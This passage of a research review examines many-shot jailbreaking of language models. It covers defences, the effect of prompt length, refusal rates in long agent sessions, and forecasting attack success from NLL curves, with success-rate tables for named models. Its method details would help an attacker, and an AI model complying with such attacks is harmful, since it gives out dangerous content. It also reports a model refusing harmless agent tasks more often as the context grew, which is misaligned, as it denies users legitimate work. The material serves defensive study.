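Anil and colleagues worry that preventing many-shot jailbreaking could damage ordinary in-context learning if both rely on the same mechanism. The similarity between the two curves is only weak evidence that they do.

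An experiment by Ackerman and Panickssery supports the concern more directly. They tried to stop the attack by adding vectors to the model's internal activations as it processed the text. The vectors were meant to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. They tried several vectors, layers and strengths, but each intervention either was too weak to stop the attack or also disrupted the model's normal use of the context.

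That is what we would expect from a shared mechanism, but a crude intervention could also damage two separate mechanisms at once. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, by contrast, almost eliminated successful attacks and left the model able to learn the digit-labelling task from examples. When the judges assessed individual replies from ordinary conversations, they found the fine-tuned model's as appropriate as the original model's.

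The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise alone, because a model can use the same mechanism to learn from every kind of example and still respond differently to what it has learned. For example, it might infer from a hundred harmful exchanges that the user wants another, and refuse for that reason. Recognising an attack from its pattern is itself a form of in-context learning, so the defence has to change how the model responds to the pattern rather than its ability to detect it.

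A narrower concern remains. Some legitimate tasks, such as writing a villain's dialogue or labelling abusive messages, require a model to follow examples that contradict its training. A defence could make the model worse at these tasks but no worse at a simple digit task, and the tests so far don't rule this out.

### Does length alone weaken refusals?

Kim and colleagues found that the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. They also replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless text. These replacements often weakened refusals as much as the harmful examples did, and sometimes more.

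If so, in-context learning can't be the whole explanation, because an unrelated essay gives a model no evidence that the assistant answers dangerous requests. Harmless questions and answers are less clear, because a model could learn from them that the assistant never refuses. Kim and colleagues favour this explanation of their results with harmless examples.

Their detailed results support a more limited claim about length. The table shows success rates for prompts with 256 examples (about 64,000 tokens) and 512 examples (about 128,000 tokens). "Hostile" refers to the instruction that pushed the model to misbehave.

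| Model | Ordinary instruction, harmful examples, 64,000 tokens | Same, 128,000 tokens | Hostile instruction, harmful examples, 128,000 tokens | Hostile instruction, harmless examples, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 92% | 87% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 22% | 14% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
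| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% | 85% | 33% |

Three of the six models hardly ever complied even with the longest prompts, so many-shot jailbreaking doesn't work on every model. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the most vulnerable Qwen model was the smallest and the most vulnerable Llama model was the largest.

The content of the examples mattered in the two models that complied most often. At 128,000 tokens, harmful examples succeeded much more often than harmless ones on Llama 3.1 70B, and somewhat more often on Qwen 2.5 7B. The claim that harmless examples work as well or better is based largely on shorter prompts, many only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens long, where length can't explain the success. The hostile instruction, which Kim and colleagues used in all their comparisons of content, probably explains much of it.

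The best evidence for an effect of length comes from Llama 3.1 70B. With harmless examples and the same hostile instruction, the attack's success rate rose from 0% at 64,000 tokens to 33% at 128,000. But Zou and colleagues found that, between the same two lengths, this model's score collapsed on tasks meant to require all the examples. The model may therefore have refused less often because it was close to the limit of its context window and was doing everything worse.

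If that is the explanation, the answers may also have been worse. The judge's instructions emphasised whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a muddled attempt to comply could count as a success. Under the ordinary instruction, the success rate for these six models never exceeded 10% when prompts filled no more than half the window, so a developer could have avoided most of the problem by limiting prompts to that length.

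With Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, the attack succeeded 31% of the time in the longest prompts when the examples were harmful. With repeated harmless examples, it succeeded only 3% of the time, down from 13% with no examples. More text alone evidently didn't make this model less likely to refuse.

Safety problems can also appear well before a model reaches its context limit. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on open-ended tasks with long inputs and found that most gave safe responses less than 55% of the time. The inputs were only about 5,000 tokens long, according to a later study of AI agents. Models that did well on short inputs weren't reliably safe on long ones. Longer inputs increased the risk by an amount that depended on the model, and relevant material in the input also contributed. The benchmark deliberately excludes many-shot jailbreaking, so its results reflect a broader weakness.

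*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that context length matters even when the added text is harmless. It keeps length fixed in its tests so that length can't explain any difference in refusals. An experimenter who adds examples without controlling for length can't tell whether the examples or the extra tokens changed the result.

### Long agent sessions

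An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Its context fills with its own earlier actions and the tools' output, so a session that runs for hours can produce a very long prompt even if no one intends an attack.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), the later study mentioned above, measured how the amount of text in the context affects agents. It used AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which an agent has simulated tools and receives either a harmful request or a harmless counterpart. The study added up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated or related text, and in one case 800,000. The table shows how refusals changed when random tokens followed the request.

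| Model | Stated context window | Refusal rate as the added text grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% |

It is unclear how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. Either way, extra text made one model refuse less and another refuse more, so no single rule about length fits all four models.

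Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate also didn't make it more capable of harm, because at 200,000 tokens its score had fallen to zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano completed only about half as many harmless tasks as before, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of its extra refusals had causes other than safety training. Both models got worse at context lengths far below their advertised limits. If a safety test reports only refusals, readers can't tell whether a model has become more cautious or less capable.

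The timing of refusals also matters. A small share came after the agent had already started the task, and by then an agent with real tools might have collected information or sent a message.

These experiments don't show that an agent's own history acts like the shots in a jailbreak. The added text was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, not a record of the agent's actions. The refusal rates in the table were also measured with the added text after the request, whereas in a long session the history normally comes before a new request. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the text before the request, performance declined more slowly.

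A link is still plausible, because an agent's past actions appear in its context as its own messages, and the basic attack uses fake messages of the same kind. Several questionable actions by the agent could therefore make another more likely.

But an attacker chooses examples that are all harmful, while an agent's history contains harmful actions only as often as the agent takes them. Consider the Bayesian learner from earlier that starts with a 1% probability of a harmful answer. After n examples, of which k were harmful, the probability becomes

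P(next action is harmful) = (k + 1)/(n + 100)

If an attacker supplies 98 harmful examples, the probability that the next action is harmful is 99/198, or 50%. If the agent instead takes 98 actions of its own, and 1% of them are harmful, that is about one harmful action, and the probability is 2/198, still about 1%. If ten happen to be harmful, the probability rises to 11/198, or 5.6%. In this model, long sessions don't become more dangerous on average, but a few become more likely to produce harmful actions and tend to stay that way.

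The calculation is a conjecture. A real model may not update like this learner, and tool outputs, which come from outside, could push the agent in one direction. There is a little evidence that a history of good behavior does no harm. In the tests by Ackerman and Panickssery, neither version of Llama 3.1 8B gave a truly inappropriate reply after long conversations in which the assistant had behaved well, including some in which it had refused a series of harmful requests and then received another. But all the conversations had to fit into 8,192 tokens, far less than a long agent session.

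### The curve as an early warning

If none of 300 sampled responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, but the NLL can measure much smaller probabilities. Anil and colleagues therefore use their power laws to predict how long a prompt must be for an attack to succeed.

Suppose a developer tests a one-word harmful answer with up to eight shots and samples 100 responses at each length. In this invented example, the NLL follows a power law with C = 15, α = 0.4 and no floor.

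| Shots | NLL | Probability of the answer | Expected harmful answers in 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 1 in 5,500 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 1 in 680 | 0.15 |

The developer has an 85% chance of seeing no harmful answer in the 400 responses. But the NLL of the harmful answer falls by about a quarter each time the number of shots doubles. If this trend continues, the harmful answer will reach a probability of 50% at about 2,100 shots. At 270 tokens per exchange, that is a prompt of 570,000 tokens, which fits into a million-token window. The developer can therefore learn about a possible failure from the NLL long before it shows up in the samples.

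The number of shots at which the model fails is much less certain than the trend toward failure. If the true exponent is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the answer's probability reaches 50% at about 900 shots. If it is 0.35, that takes about 6,300. A floor of 0.5 would change the four NLLs in the table by less than 0.05 but raise the forecast to about 26,000 shots, or 7 million tokens, far more than a million-token window holds. A forecast that extends the curve to hundreds of times the tested length should therefore include a range and show how a nonzero floor would change the result.

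A falling NLL on long answers can also be a false alarm. Kim and colleagues compared the two measures on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the NLL fell steadily while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They take this as a reason to use success rates instead. The pattern alone is consistent with an early warning, since the NLL should fall before the success rate rises. But their other results for this model, with an ordinary instruction and harmful examples, show no successes even at 128,000 tokens. The NLL may therefore have fallen because the model was getting better at predicting the wording, not because it was becoming more likely to comply. Measuring the NLL of a short, fixed phrase that opens every compliant answer, as Arora and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

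A smooth curve can also give false reassurance. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate went from 6% at 128 shots to 4% at 256, then jumped to 78% at 512. The earlier success rates gave no sign of that jump. An NLL curve might have given some warning, but if the model failed because it was nearing the end of its context window, a formula fitted to shorter prompts couldn't have predicted it, because the power law describes learning from examples and has no term for a model losing its ability to use the context.

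Developers can check a forecast directly if the predicted length fits in the model's context window. They can use a falling NLL to choose which behaviours to test in longer prompts, then sample responses at those lengths to see whether the model complies. Extrapolation is most useful when developers are planning a larger window. A falling curve is then a good reason to delay that window until they have tested it, but a flat curve isn't enough to show that it will be safe.
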